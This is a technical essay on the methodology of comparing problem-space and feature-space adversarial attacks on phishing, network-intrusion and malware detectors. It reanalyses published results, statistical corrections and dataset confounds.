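The observed variance $s_d^2$ is too small on average, because correlated results cluster together, and its expected value is only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which to multiply $s_d^2$:

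$$\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

Nobody can estimate $\rho$ reliably from the splits. Nadeau and Bengio suggest setting it to the share of the data in the test set, which makes the second term equal to the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. For 50 splits at 80/20, the factor rises from $1/50 = 0.02$ to $0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27$. The standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.27/0.02} \approx 3.7$, and $t$ is divided by the same amount. Running more splits would not help much, since the factor cannot fall below 0.25. Without the correction, an experimenter could make almost any difference significant by running more splits.

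The results below show how the correction changes the low-effort attack's results, assuming the two rates in each trial are uncorrelated. A $t$ above about 2.01 is significant.

| Dataset and classifier | Fall, in points | $t$, uncorrected | $t$, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| δPhish, logistic regression | 50 | 34 | 9.3 |
| δPhish, random forest | 18 | 27 | 7.2 |
| δPhish, neural network | 11 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
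| Zenodo, logistic regression | 66 | 59 | 16 |
| Zenodo, random forest | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Zenodo, neural network | 3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

Apruzzese and colleagues report that the low-effort attack affects five of these six detectors. After the correction, three results remain clearly significant. The result for the neural network on δPhish just misses the threshold, and would reach it only if the network's two rates were strongly correlated (about 0.8). On Zenodo, neither the neural network's drop nor the random forest's is significant.

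These figures are only illustrative, because the correction assumes that every split draws its own test pages, and it is unclear whether the attacks used new pages each time. Apruzzese and colleagues write that the attacks used different malicious samples across the repetitions, but Yuan and colleagues write that they picked the 100 pages in the first trial and used them throughout. If the pages were fixed, the 50 trials show how much the results vary with retraining, but not with the choice of pages.

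Reusing the pages could also have contaminated the later trials. Each page in the first test set had an 80% chance of being in the training set of any later split. So unless the researchers kept the 100 pages out of later training sets, which neither paper mentions, a typical later model was trained on about 80 of the originals. It may have detected their altered versions more easily than a deployed detector would.

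### Two controls in the published results

The attack and its attack space should make no difference to two of the comparisons in the tables, so these comparisons show roughly how much the numbers vary for other reasons.

The informed and less informed website attacks change the address in the same way, because knowing the threshold adds nothing when a shortened address is already far below it. Apruzzese and colleagues say that the two sets of results for this change match perfectly. They agree to within 5 points for 17 of the 18 detectors. The exception is logistic regression with all features on δPhish, which caught 47% of the pages in one run and 73% in the other, a gap of 26 points. The new addresses contain random characters and some features depend on outside services, so the two runs may have produced different vectors. The same detector also gave the most striking result for the less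 informed attack on δPhish, when the combined attack cut its detection rate from 86% to 36%. The informed version of the combined attack left it at 63%.

The other control uses the detectors that take only the address as input. An attack on the HTML should leave their outputs unchanged, and on δPhish it does. On Zenodo, however, the neural network's score fell from 0.96 to 0.93 after the low-effort HTML attack. Welch's test gives a $t$ of about 10, which is very strong evidence of a difference. The ML-space attack on the HTML features also coincides with a fall, from 0.96 to 0.95, although by definition it changes no address features.

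So on Zenodo, the neural network's detection rate can shift by 3 points without any attack visible to the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues reported a fall of that size as significant for the network with all features. Their $p$-value of 0.002 accounts for variation between training splits, but not for a change in the outside services, a different random address or a mistake in processing one set of pages.

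For the random forest, the gap between website attacks and ML-space attacks is 92 points on δPhish and 91 on Zenodo, which is too large to be produced by overlapping splits or a discrepancy of 26 points. The experiment is good evidence that an intruder who overwrites most of the vector does far more damage than a phisher who makes one blind edit to a page, but it is poor evidence about differences of a few points. Because the two attackers changed different numbers of features, the experiment cannot show how much of the 92 points comes from the attack space itself.

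### Changes in more than one space

An intruder who can write to the detector's internals usually owns the phishing page too, and can change both. Yuan and colleagues tested such combined attacks. They added 37 new changes to the HTML, 24 of them in the website space, and tried 66 combinations. They report in their abstract that changing the problem space and the feature space together can reduce the detection rate from 0.95 to 0.

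That happened to the random forest that used only HTML features on δPhish, when the researchers combined a website change with a preprocessing change. But the website change alone cut the same detector's detection rate from 0.95 to 0. With all 57 features, the forest caught 4% of the pages after either the website change alone or the combination. The preprocessing change had no measurable effect in either case. The headline figure therefore shows the strength of one edit to the page, which a visitor would not notice, and provides little evidence about the value of working in two spaces.

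The same edit changes the order of the attack spaces. For the forest with all features, the detection rate was 0.04 after the strongest website change in the extension, 0.91 after the preprocessing change that Yuan and colleagues chose for their main comparison, and 0.80 after their ML-space change. In the original experiment, the ML-space attack on HTML features had reduced this detector's rate to 0.00.

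Part of the reason is that the extension uses the names of the spaces differently. The original attacks changed the vector directly, but the extension's preprocessing and ML-space changes mostly edit the HTML in ways that would ruin the page for a visitor, such as deleting all its text, and then extract features as usual. When one of these ML-space changes removed all the HTML, the forest flagged every page as phishing. Another part of the reason is that the main comparison shows the most damaging of many website changes. The best of 24 attempts will usually look stronger than the best of six or seven, even if the typical attempt is no better.

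Better evidence for combining changes comes from detectors that the researchers did not build. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, run by security companies, offered eight detectors that read only HTML and returned a probability of phishing for each of ten pages. On two detectors, one combination of two changes lowered the average probability more than either change alone. On the first, the average was 0.52 after one change, 0.67 after the other and 0.41 after both. On the second, it was 0.51, 0.66 and 0.38. On the other six, the combination did about as well as the stronger change alone. Participants could submit only HTML, so both changes must have been edits to the page. The result therefore supports combining two edits, whichever attack space the researchers assign them to.

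Yuan and colleagues also used the competition to test the original low-effort attack on detectors other than the laboratory's own. They applied the HTML edit from δPhish to the ten pages, without using the detectors' outputs to adjust it. Average confidence across all eight detectors fell by 3.4%. On the two most affected detectors it fell by 17.5%, but most pages stayed above 0.5 and would still have counted as phishing. One page dropped from 0.90 to 0.43 on both of these detectors, and another from 0.90 to 0.49 on one of them. The Zenodo results also suggest a small average effect with a few large individual ones, although the variation there was between trained models rather than pages.

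The project's website, SpacePhish (2022), reports that the conference's reviewers reproduced the results from the released code and data. This makes an error in running the code less likely, but a rerun would also reproduce any fault in the pages, the extractor or the attacked samples. It also does not test whether the findings hold for other phishing pages. Researchers replicating the experiment independently would collect new pages, write a new extractor and draw fresh pages to attack in every split. They would have to save each page's address and HTML when they collect it, because phishing sites go offline quickly and an unsaved page could not be edited later.

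## Why results from different datasets cannot be compared directly

*SpacePhish* ran every attack on two datasets, but its results support comparisons only within each dataset. The invented example with datasets A and B showed how changing the dataset can hide the effect of the attack space. Some of the clearest early evidence of how large the dataset's own effect is in practice comes from image classifiers, where an experimenter can alter a whole dataset and change nothing else.

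### How the data alone can change robustness

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), Ding, Lui and colleagues altered two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), without changing what the pictures show. They trained new networks on each altered version and attacked them only on images from that version. Some networks had ordinary training, and others had adversarial training, which means they were trained on images that an attack had already changed. On CIFAR-10 the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

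One alteration, gamma mapping, brightens or darkens a picture by replacing each pixel value $x$ (between 0 and 1) with $x^\gamma$. As $\gamma$ went from 0.6 to 1.4, the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on unattacked images hardly changed, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely, both with and without an attack. A second alteration, saturation, pushes pixel values towards 0 or 1. As saturation rose to level 16, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks rose from 43.2% to 79.7% on attacked images and fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on unattacked ones.

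Part of the explanation may be that a fixed limit on the attacker allows different changes in each version. For example, two dark pixels with values 0.10 and 0.15 are 0.069 apart after a mapping with $\gamma = 0.6$, more than twice the attacker's limit of 0.031. With $\gamma = 1.4$ they are only 0.030 apart, so the attacker can turn one into the other.

The number of features can matter for a similar reason. Suppose a classifier adds up $n$ features with weights $w_i$, and the attacker may change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. The largest possible change in the score is

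$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

If an attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, and each of a linear classifier's $n$ weights has size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that the weight vector has length 1, the attacker can shift the score by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.32 for 10 features and 0.75 for 57. Having more features does not necessarily make a classifier weaker, because the scores of the two classes may also lie further apart. But the same $\varepsilon$ allows different shifts in the score on datasets with different numbers of features, so the attacks are not equivalent.

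Datasets also differ in how hard their samples are. Imagine a detector that catches 95% of attacked samples that are easy to recognise and 50% of those that are hard, whichever dataset they come from. If 80% of one dataset's samples are easy, the detector catches 86% of them overall. If only 30% of another's are easy, it catches 63.5%. The gap of 22.5 points comes entirely from the mix. Controlling for difficulty, as Mehrbakhsh and colleagues propose, removes it. The experimenter computes the detection rate $R_k$ at each level of difficulty $k$ and averages the rates with the same shares $p_k$ for both datasets:

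$$R_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_k p_k R_k$$

Comparing samples of equal difficulty across datasets requires a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the detector under attack, such as the share of other classifiers that misclassify the unattacked sample. Both datasets also need samples at every level of difficulty.

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, tackled a different obstacle, that classifiers on two datasets usually start from different accuracies. If $f(\varepsilon)$ is a model's accuracy under an attack of strength $\varepsilon$, their measure is the area under the accuracy curve, divided by the area it would have if the attack did nothing:

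$$R = \frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_0)} \int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

This $R$ is not the detection rate. A value of 1 means that accuracy never changed. Suppose one model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 0.97 to 0.77 and another's from 0.82 to 0.65. The first lost 20 points and the second 17, but both have an $R$ of about 0.90 because each lost about the same proportion of its starting accuracy.

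Using this measure, Kunhardt and colleagues found that networks trained on MNIST were more robust than networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each of three network designs, they trained 20 networks per dataset, pairing each MNIST network with a CIFAR-10 network that had the same random starting weights. The result held at every stage of training they checked, except the first pass through the data for one design. They then blended each digit with a photograph in equal parts and trained some networks to classify the digit and others to classify the object. After the first pass, the digit networks were more robust, although both groups were trained on the same kind of image, so the task affected robustness. The images also affected it, since networks trained to classify digits in plain MNIST images were generally more robust than those trained to classify them in blends.

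Kunhardt and colleagues attacked with a single gradient step, which is a weak attack, and they acknowledge that a stronger one might change the results. Comparing datasets by $R$ also requires assuming that guessing does equally well on both. A malware or phishing detector that flags everything keeps a perfect detection rate at any $\varepsilon$, so it scores $R = 1$. Dividing by the starting accuracy corrects only for differences in starting accuracy. The brightness, difficulty and dimension of the data still affect $R$, which is why Kunhardt and colleagues could use it to show that datasets differ.

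If a change of dataset moved every model's robustness by the same amount, at least the ranking of models would carry over. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, found that it doesn't. They reviewed 16 earlier papers on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers, and each had used a single X-ray dataset. Their own evaluation covered three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases. These are the percentages of attacked images for which three of the models still ranked the right disease first:

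| Model trained on | Images from NIH | Images from CheXpert | Images from PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8 | 34.4 | 3.3 |
| PadChest | 8.3 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| MIMIC | 8.2 | 5.7 | 17.5 |

The NIH model is the most robust of the three on the first two sets of images and the least robust on the third. Models were not reliably more robust on images from their own source. The ranking of two network designs trained on the same combined data also reversed between NIH and PadChest.

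These percentages reflect both ordinary errors and weakness under attack, because a model may have misclassified many of the images before anyone changed them. The attack also seems to have worked badly in some cases. When Ghamizi and colleagues allowed larger changes, the share of images classified correctly rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. A thorough attack could not produce this rise, because a larger allowance includes every smaller change. Some of the differences between datasets may therefore reflect how well the attack searched.

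### The same features on two networks

Giving two security datasets the same features still leaves much uncontrolled, as Atif and Ali (2026) show in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*. They used two public collections of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which different institutions recorded on different networks. Both were available as flow records, each of which summarises one connection by its duration, packets, bytes and so on. Both sets of records were extracted from raw traffic and had the same 43 features in the same order. Atif and Ali drew 50,000 benign and 50,000 malicious flows from each collection, so the class balance was also equal.

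They trained XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the last. They measured its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with the true positive rate. When the model was tested on the network it had learned from, it scored 0.997 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.978 on the other dataset. A model trained on UNSW-NB15 scored 0.81 on the other dataset. A model trained on the other dataset scored 0.07 on UNSW-NB15 and caught only 3.9% of the attacks, even though nobody had tried to evade it.

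Even 0.81 is probably too high. Atif and Ali suspected that some features revealed which machine had sent the traffic, such as the time-to-live value, a counter whose starting point depends on the sender's operating system. In UNSW-NB15, benign and malicious traffic came from different machines, so a classifier can do well by recognising the machine, much as the Android detectors had learned to recognise an app store. Atif and Ali removed suspect features in three stages. The score on the second network went from 0.05 to 0.03 to 0.81, while the score on the first stayed between 0.996 and 0.998. They kept the third set of features because it did best on the second network, and then reported its score on that same network. Training on the second network and testing on the first, a test that played no part in the choice, gave 0.07.

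Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks transfer between datasets. In a conference talk, they reported training a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of two datasets, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. They generated evasive samples against each of the four models, using an attack that needs only the model's decisions, and tested the samples on all four. Between models trained on the same dataset, 89–100% of the attacks succeeded. Between models trained on different datasets, 5–44% succeeded, even with only ten features that have the same meaning in both. An analysis of those ten features found the two datasets well separated. Harmonising the features makes the columns comparable, but the traffic still comes from two different networks.

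Patil and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between datasets is a natural obstacle to attacks. They may be right, but the success rates can't establish this unless we also know how the target model classified the same flows before the attack. If a model already misses 40 of 100 unchanged flows from the foreign network, a success rate of 44% would mean that the attack added about four evasions. A low rate is ambiguous too. Atif and Ali also tested a language model fine-tuned on flow records, and it flagged 78% of the benign flows on the unfamiliar network. Attacks would rarely succeed against such a detector because it flags almost everything.

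### What a shared dataset has to contain

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to run both attacks on the same dataset. That dataset must contain the original objects, not just precomputed features, because a problem-space attack needs an object to transform, and there is usually no way to reconstruct one from its feature vector.

For network traffic there are several stages between the attacker's machine and the classifier, and what the dataset's makers stored decides where a researcher can introduce a change:

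| What is available | Where a researcher can make changes |
|---|---|
| Feature vectors | The classifier's input |
| Flow records | The records, and everything computed from them |
| Captured packets | The packets, the records and the vectors |
| The network, or a faithful copy of it | The attacker's own actions, and everything after them |

Public packet captures also let researchers correct faults found in the original CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018 flow records. Verkerken and colleagues extracted the flows again with a repaired tool before using these datasets. Atif and Ali needed raw captures to compute the common features in their study. But raw data is harder to share. Verkerken and colleagues recorded a private home network and published only the flow records, to protect the owners' privacy. Other researchers can retrain classifiers on those records but can't test a change to the packets.

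### Zenodo and δPhish

Both *SpacePhish* datasets pass this test because they contain each page's address and HTML, so each can be used to compare attack spaces. A comparison between the two datasets would also reflect at least three other differences. δPhish is larger than the Zenodo sample, it has more than five benign pages for every phishing page while the Zenodo sample has one, and the researchers used a different HTML edit on each dataset. Class balance alone can change detection rates, and so can the choice of edit, as the later swap of the two edits showed.

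The published averages for logistic regression with all 57 features illustrate the problem with directly comparing results from different datasets. The website attack is the informed version, and both attacks changed the address and the HTML.

| Dataset | No attack | Website attack | Preprocessing attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| δPhish | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Zenodo | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

On each dataset the preprocessing attack did more damage, by 31 points on δPhish and 26 on Zenodo. Now take the website attack from Zenodo and the preprocessing attack from δPhish. Both leave detection at 0.32, so the attack space seems to make no difference. Allowing for the starting rates makes matters worse, because detection fell by 66 points in the first case and 54 in the second, and the website attack now looks 12 points stronger. (The 31 points are rough, since this detector's website results on δPhish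 varied a good deal between runs. The misleading comparison doesn't use that figure.)

In the invented example, the difference between attack spaces was the same on both datasets and was hidden only because the comparison mixed them. In real results, the difference can vary between datasets. For the random forest, the preprocessing attack did 6 points more damage than the website attack on δPhish and 73 points more on Zenodo. Each figure is a fair comparison for its own dataset, but we could not have predicted either one from the other.

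The researchers could have avoided some of the differences. Zenodo is large enough to provide a sample that matches δPhish in size and balance, and they could have applied both HTML edits to both datasets. Any remaining gap would then have come from the pages themselves.

### Launching the attack again

Verkerken and colleagues argue that studies of network detectors have mostly changed data that an attacker cannot reach. They gathered 316 papers by starting from six well-known works and following citations to three of them. A keyword search reduced these to 201 that seemed to be about adversarial attacks, and two researchers examined how each one made its changes. They found none in which the attacker issued different commands on a machine the attacker controlled. One 2024 paper may qualify, since it delayed traffic through the settings of the attacking machine, but this requires administrator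 rights and the paper does not clearly state what its attacker may do. Only 12 of the 201 studies recorded their own network traffic. Verkerken and colleagues accept that a citation-based search can miss papers, but the general pattern is hard to doubt.

In their own experiment, Verkerken and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on benign traffic and a password-guessing attack on remote logins. CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018 both contain this attack, made by a tool with one of its options switched on. They then tested the classifiers on the same attack with the option switched off. The option affects how the tool spreads login attempts over connections, so it changes many features of a flow at once. Neither dataset includes the attack with the option off, so they generated it in a network simulator set up to resemble the original networks.

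With the option on, every classifier detected at least 99% of the flows in the original recordings. With it off, all five models trained on CICIDS2018 detected none. Among the models trained on CICIDS2017, the support vector machine and the neural network detected none, the decision tree detected 22%, and the random forest detected 49%, while the gradient-boosted trees (XGB) still detected 98.6%.

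That exception disappeared when Verkerken and colleagues trained the same kind of model on every type of attack in CICIDS2017. The detection rate on the changed attack fell from 0.986 to below 0.001, although the new model caught more than 99.9% of the attacks in the original test data. They interpret this as a case where learning to recognise many attacks weakens a model against a particular one. Whether or not that is the mechanism, only the training data changed, while the classifier type, the attack and the simulator stayed the same. Two papers could therefore report detection rates for gradient-boosted trees on CICIDS2017 that differ by 98 percentage points only because they trained on different attacks from the dataset.

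The comparison between the original and the changed attack is less clean. The traffic with the option on came from the benchmark's network, and the traffic with it off came from a simulator, so the attack and the recording environment changed together. The natural control is to run the original attack in the simulator as well. Verkerken and colleagues did something close to this for another purpose. To see whether network conditions affect detection, they simulated the original attack under 24 combinations of delay, packet loss, corruption and duplication. Set beside the main experiment, these runs give the following detection rates, all on simulated traffic:

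| Classifier | CICIDS2017, option on | CICIDS2017, option off | CICIDS2018, option on | CICIDS2018, option off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.743 | 0.224 | 0.729 | 0.000 |
| Random forest | 0.993 | 0.490 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.883 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.749 | 0.000 | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Neural network | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.749 | 0.000 |

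For most of the models, the option still accounts for most of the fall. The neural network trained on CICIDS2017 scored 0.998 on the original recording, 0.822 in the simulator with the option on, and zero with it off. But the random forest trained on CICIDS2018 missed every simulated flow even with the option on, so its fall from 1 to 0 is not evidence about the option. The gradient-boosted trees trained on CICIDS2017 did better against the changed attack than against the original.

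These runs are an imperfect control because they include poor network conditions that the main experiment may not have had. A second set of runs, in which the attacking machine had a newer operating system, gave similar results, with at least 0.75 for every model except the same random forest, which again detected nothing. An exact control would repeat the main experiment's settings with only the option restored, but Verkerken and colleagues do not report one.

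The strongest evidence comes from the home network, where no simulator was involved. It had more than 35 active devices. From one laptop, Verkerken and colleagues attacked another with the option on and then with it off, and recorded both on the same day. They trained on one version and tested on the other:

| Classifier | Trained with option on, tested with it off | Trained with option off, tested with it on |
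|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Neural network | 0.00 | 1.00 |

All the models detected almost every instance of the attack version they were trained on. The gradient-boosted trees caught 98.6% of the changed attack after training on CICIDS2017, but none of it here. So changing one option can be enough to defeat a detector, though the second column shows that it isn't always. This evidence still comes from one attack between one pair of machines.

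In an appendix, Verkerken and colleagues extend the test to other detectors, attacks and data. Detection by three more complex detectors, one of them a commercial language model, also fell from about 99% or more to zero. All five original types of classifier missed every changed version of a denial-of-service attack, but they still caught between 57% and 71% of changed port scans. The appendix has no runs of the unchanged attacks in the simulator, so the effect of changing the attacks cannot be separated from the effect of the simulator. Some port scans close to the benchmark's own had little effect on detection, which is some indirect evidence that the simulator does not make every attack undetectable. Results on another benchmark, from a network of smart devices, are weaker evidence because its documentation does not give the original commands. Verkerken and colleagues could say only that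 they had reason to think theirs were different.

### Editing stored records as a substitute

Rerunning an attack is laborious, so a researcher may prefer to edit existing records. Verkerken and colleagues tried this on the home-network data. One version of the attack makes about six times as many login attempts per connection as the other, so they multiplied or divided the packet and byte counts by six and recalculated the features that depend on them. The edited records satisfied the rules for what a flow can look like. They then tested these records on models trained on the real version that the records were supposed to imitate. The models would have detected nearly all of them if the imitation had been good.

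The neural network and the support vector machine did. The three tree-based models caught none. A researcher relying on the edited records would have concluded that the attack evades those models, when they detect the real thing almost perfectly. The recordings show why the shortcut failed. Between the two real versions, flow duration differed by a factor of more than four, and dozens of other features moved by amounts with no simple relation to six. (The paper is inconsistent about which version has the longer flows.)

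Verkerken and colleagues conclude that reproducing such a change by editing features is almost impossible. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because they chose a simple rule and chose not to use the differences they had already measured. A better model of the tool might reproduce the change more accurately, but a researcher would need real traffic to check this, and could then use that traffic instead of the imitation.

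### Three figures for tree-based detectors

Other recent results for tree-based network detectors look contradictory side by side. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) attacked random forests and XGBoost models on a corrected version of CICIDS2017, changing only the features that an attacker can control. At a budget of 0.2, both still detected 99.7% of the attacked flows. The study also used an exact solver to look for any evasion within the permitted range, in case the attack search had missed some. Across all runs, the solver found 55 evasions and left 49 flows undecided. In Atif and Ali's evasion test on UNSW-NB15, an XGBoost model caught only 45% of the attacked flows at a strength of 0.2. Verkerken and colleagues' gradient-boosted trees caught fewer than 0.1% on corrected CICIDS2017 data.

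The three results could all be correct. Atif and Ali used a different network and different features, and they use 0.2 differently, to mean moving 23 features a fifth of the way towards the average benign flow. The other two studies share a source of data, but the guarantee covers only a limited range around each recorded flow. The flows of the changed login attack may well fall outside that range, given how far their features moved. A researcher could check by launching the changed attack again, extracting the features that the solver used and seeing whether any of the new flows lie within the range.

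## Using the same feature extractor and the same classifier

Two attacks that start from the same dataset can still be tested against different detectors. Papers often describe both attacks as targeting "the same classifier", but that phrase has at least three meanings.

### Three meanings of "the same classifier"

"The same classifier" can mean the same algorithm, such as a random forest. It can mean the same training procedure, which also fixes the settings and how the experimenter draws the training data. Or it can mean a single trained detector, with the same weights and operating point.

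| What the two attacks share | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | Training data, training method, settings, features, weights, threshold |
| Training procedure | The random draw of data, the random starting weights, and so the finished weights |
| Trained weights and operating point | Feature extraction, starting samples, the attacker's knowledge and budget |

Sharing the algorithm guarantees very little. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, trained neural networks to detect Android malware, using one design and identical starting weights. Against an attack that could change up to 25 features per app, a network with ordinary training still detected 15% of the malware, and one with adversarial training detected 38%. If one paper had attacked the first network by editing apps and another had attacked the second by editing vectors, a reader could easily have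 credited those 23 points to the attack space. (Even the training method may not explain all of them, because the two networks had false positive rates of 0.4% and 1.6%.)

Sharing the training procedure is better, but retraining still changes the weights. The 50 random forests in *SpacePhish* came from one procedure, yet some were far more vulnerable than others to the same attack. An attack computed for one set of weights may also fail against the next. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) trained three kinds of network detector and retrained them daily. Changing the feature vectors using the gradients of one day's model sharply reduced that model's accuracy, but accuracy was back above 90% with the models retrained a day later.

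Their result suggests that a feature-space attack will look weaker than it is if a researcher computes it on one trained model and tests it on another, while the problem-space attack queries its target directly. The result does not isolate the effect of changing the weights, because each retraining also used another day's traffic. It is also not a detection rate, because they changed the benign flows in the test set too.

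A comparison of attack spaces needs the same trained detector for both attacks. The experimenter trains a model, runs both attacks against it, records the difference, and only then retrains and repeats. *SpacePhish* kept the detector fixed within each trial.

### The same operating point

If both attacks target one finished detector, the experimenter can keep its threshold fixed. Comparing several detectors is harder because a score of 0.8 may be unusually high for one model but ordinary for another. The usual solution is to set each detector's threshold to produce the same false positive rate on a shared set of benign samples.

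That is what Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) did in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, a study of Windows malware detectors that adapt to new malware every month. They compared nine models at false positive rates of 0.5, 1 and 2%. For one of these models, the same feature-space attack had an average success rate of 40%, 27% and 18% respectively. A higher permitted false positive rate means a lower threshold, so the attacker has to push the score further down. Two papers could attack identical weights and report 40% and 18%. (The set of attacked samples also grew with the false positive rate, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.)

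Some attacks have to be rerun for each threshold. MalGuise, the problem-space attack in this study, searches for changes to a program file that lower the detector's score and stops once the score drops below the threshold. A program that scores just below the 0.5% threshold will often still score above the 2% threshold. The feature-space attack ignores the threshold and uses all its permitted steps. Reusing one set of attacked samples at every operating point would therefore handicap only the problem-space attack. Li and colleagues ran MalGuise separately at all three operating points when they generated training samples for their defences.

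### Every step between the object and the score

Feature extraction is rarely the last step before the classifier. The network detector that elShehaby and Matrawy built also standardises the extracted values, turns categories into columns of zeros and ones, and keeps 50 of about 80 features. A change to the traffic can affect the classification only if it still alters the classifier's input after these steps.

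Let $e$ be the extraction of raw feature values, $c$ the integrity checks, which pass a vector unchanged or reject it, and $s$ the scaling and selection. With $h$ as the classifier's score, the attacks in the three spaces produce

$$h(s(c(e(T(z))))), \qquad h(s(c(e(z)+\delta))), \qquad h(s(c(e(z)))+\delta')$$

for a change to the object, a change before the checks and a change to the classifier's input. The functions $e$, $c$, $s$ and $h$ have to be the same in all three expressions, down to the version of the software and the cut-offs inside it.

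Scaling is easy to overlook. Standardisation replaces a feature value $x$ with $(x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. A raw change of $\delta$ therefore changes the classifier's input by $\delta/\sigma$. Like the weights, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are part of the trained detector, so an experimenter who recalculates them for the attacked samples has changed the detector.

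Data cleaning can have a similar effect. When elShehaby and Matrawy removed a few extreme records, they reduced the range of one feature, the length of the longest packet the destination sends back, from 0–6,000 bytes to 0–1,500. They standardised their features, but if they had scaled this one to run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.1 would have meant 600 bytes before the cleaning and 150 after.

A feature-space attack that skips a step can produce inputs that the full detector would never pass to its classifier. It might set a yes-or-no feature to 0.4, or lengthen a connection while shortening the gaps between packets in both directions. Skipping the integrity checks turns a preprocessing-space attack into an ML-space attack, which is legitimate if the paper discloses it. If the checks run, the experimenter should count the rejected vectors as failed attacks. Suppose the checks reject 40 of 100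 altered vectors and 30 of the other 60 evade the classifier. The success rate is 30%, and leaving out the rejected vectors would raise it to 50%.

The exact version of the extractor matters most to the problem-space attack. One of the two HTML edits that Apruzzese and colleagues used exploited the way the extractor counts links to make it miss some. If somebody had corrected the count between two experiments, the edit might have stopped working, while an attack that overwrites the resulting feature would have worked as before. The feature-space attack would then have looked stronger only because the extractor had changed.

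*SpacePhish* used one extractor throughout, but Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the feature values they predicted for the preprocessing attack did not exactly match those the real edits produced. They had both vectors for each page, so subtracting one from the other would show which features they had predicted wrongly.

The experimenter can also run a simple test of whether two attacks pass through the same detector. The experimenter edits a page, extracts its vector, and inserts that vector at the point where the feature-space attack makes its changes. The detector should give the inserted vector the same score as the edited page. If it doesn't, the two routes differ somewhere, and the experimenter should find out where before comparing any attacks. For features that depend on outside services, it also helps to extract the unedited page's features again at the same time as the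 edited page's, in case the services' results have changed.

### Two tracks of an Android malware competition

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, ran a competition at a 2025 conference on secure machine learning. It tested Android malware detectors in both attack spaces, with one track for each. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe the rules and results. In both tracks, defenders trained detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017–2019, and the organisers tested them on about 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020–2022. A detector qualified only if its false positive rate was at most 1%.

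The attacks in Track 1 modified feature vectors. Every detector had to use the DREBIN features or a subset of them. The full set has about 1.46 million yes-or-no facts about an app, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a certain network address. The attacker knew the features and could see the detector's score.

In Track 2, the attacker modified the apps themselves, and defenders could extract whatever features they liked. According to the rules, the attacker knew neither the model nor its features. However, the attacks in both tracks used the detector's score to pick the most promising sets of changes, which a genetic algorithm repeatedly combined and varied. Track 2 allowed only changes after which the app could still be built.

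The table shows the percentage of malware detected before the attacks and under the strongest attack in each track. The strongest attacks had the same nominal limit on changed features.

| Detector | No attack | Track 1, vectors | Track 2, apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| SecSVM | 75.4 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 75.4 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| DREBIN | 77.3 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| C-PCT | 59.6 / 59.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |

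(DeepTrust, which passes an app through a sequence of neural networks, won track 1 but was not an official entry in track 2. The DREBIN detector is a linear classifier that uses the features of the same name.)

All five detectors did better in track 2, but the gap between the tracks does not measure the effect of the attack space, because other things change too. In track 2 the attacker no longer knows the features, and the defender can replace the feature extractor, which in practice means replacing the classifier as well. A defender who chose features that are hard to change would do better in track 2 even if editing apps were no harder than editing vectors.

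Most entrants probably didn't use this freedom. DeepTrust, SecSVM, SVM-CB and DREBIN have the same detection and false positive rates on unattacked apps in both tracks, so they were probably the same detectors with the same features. For these four, the gap still reflects differences in both the attack space and the attacker's knowledge, and it ranges from 3 points for SVM-CB to 58 for DeepTrust. C-PCT's detection rate before the attack differs slightly between the tracks, by about five apps, so its two entries may not have been identical.

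To isolate the effect of the attack space, the organisers could add a track in which attackers edit real apps, defenders must use the DREBIN features, and attackers know what those features are. Comparing this track with track 1 would show the effect of having to edit a real app, and comparing it with track 2 would show the combined effect of hiding the features and letting defenders choose them.

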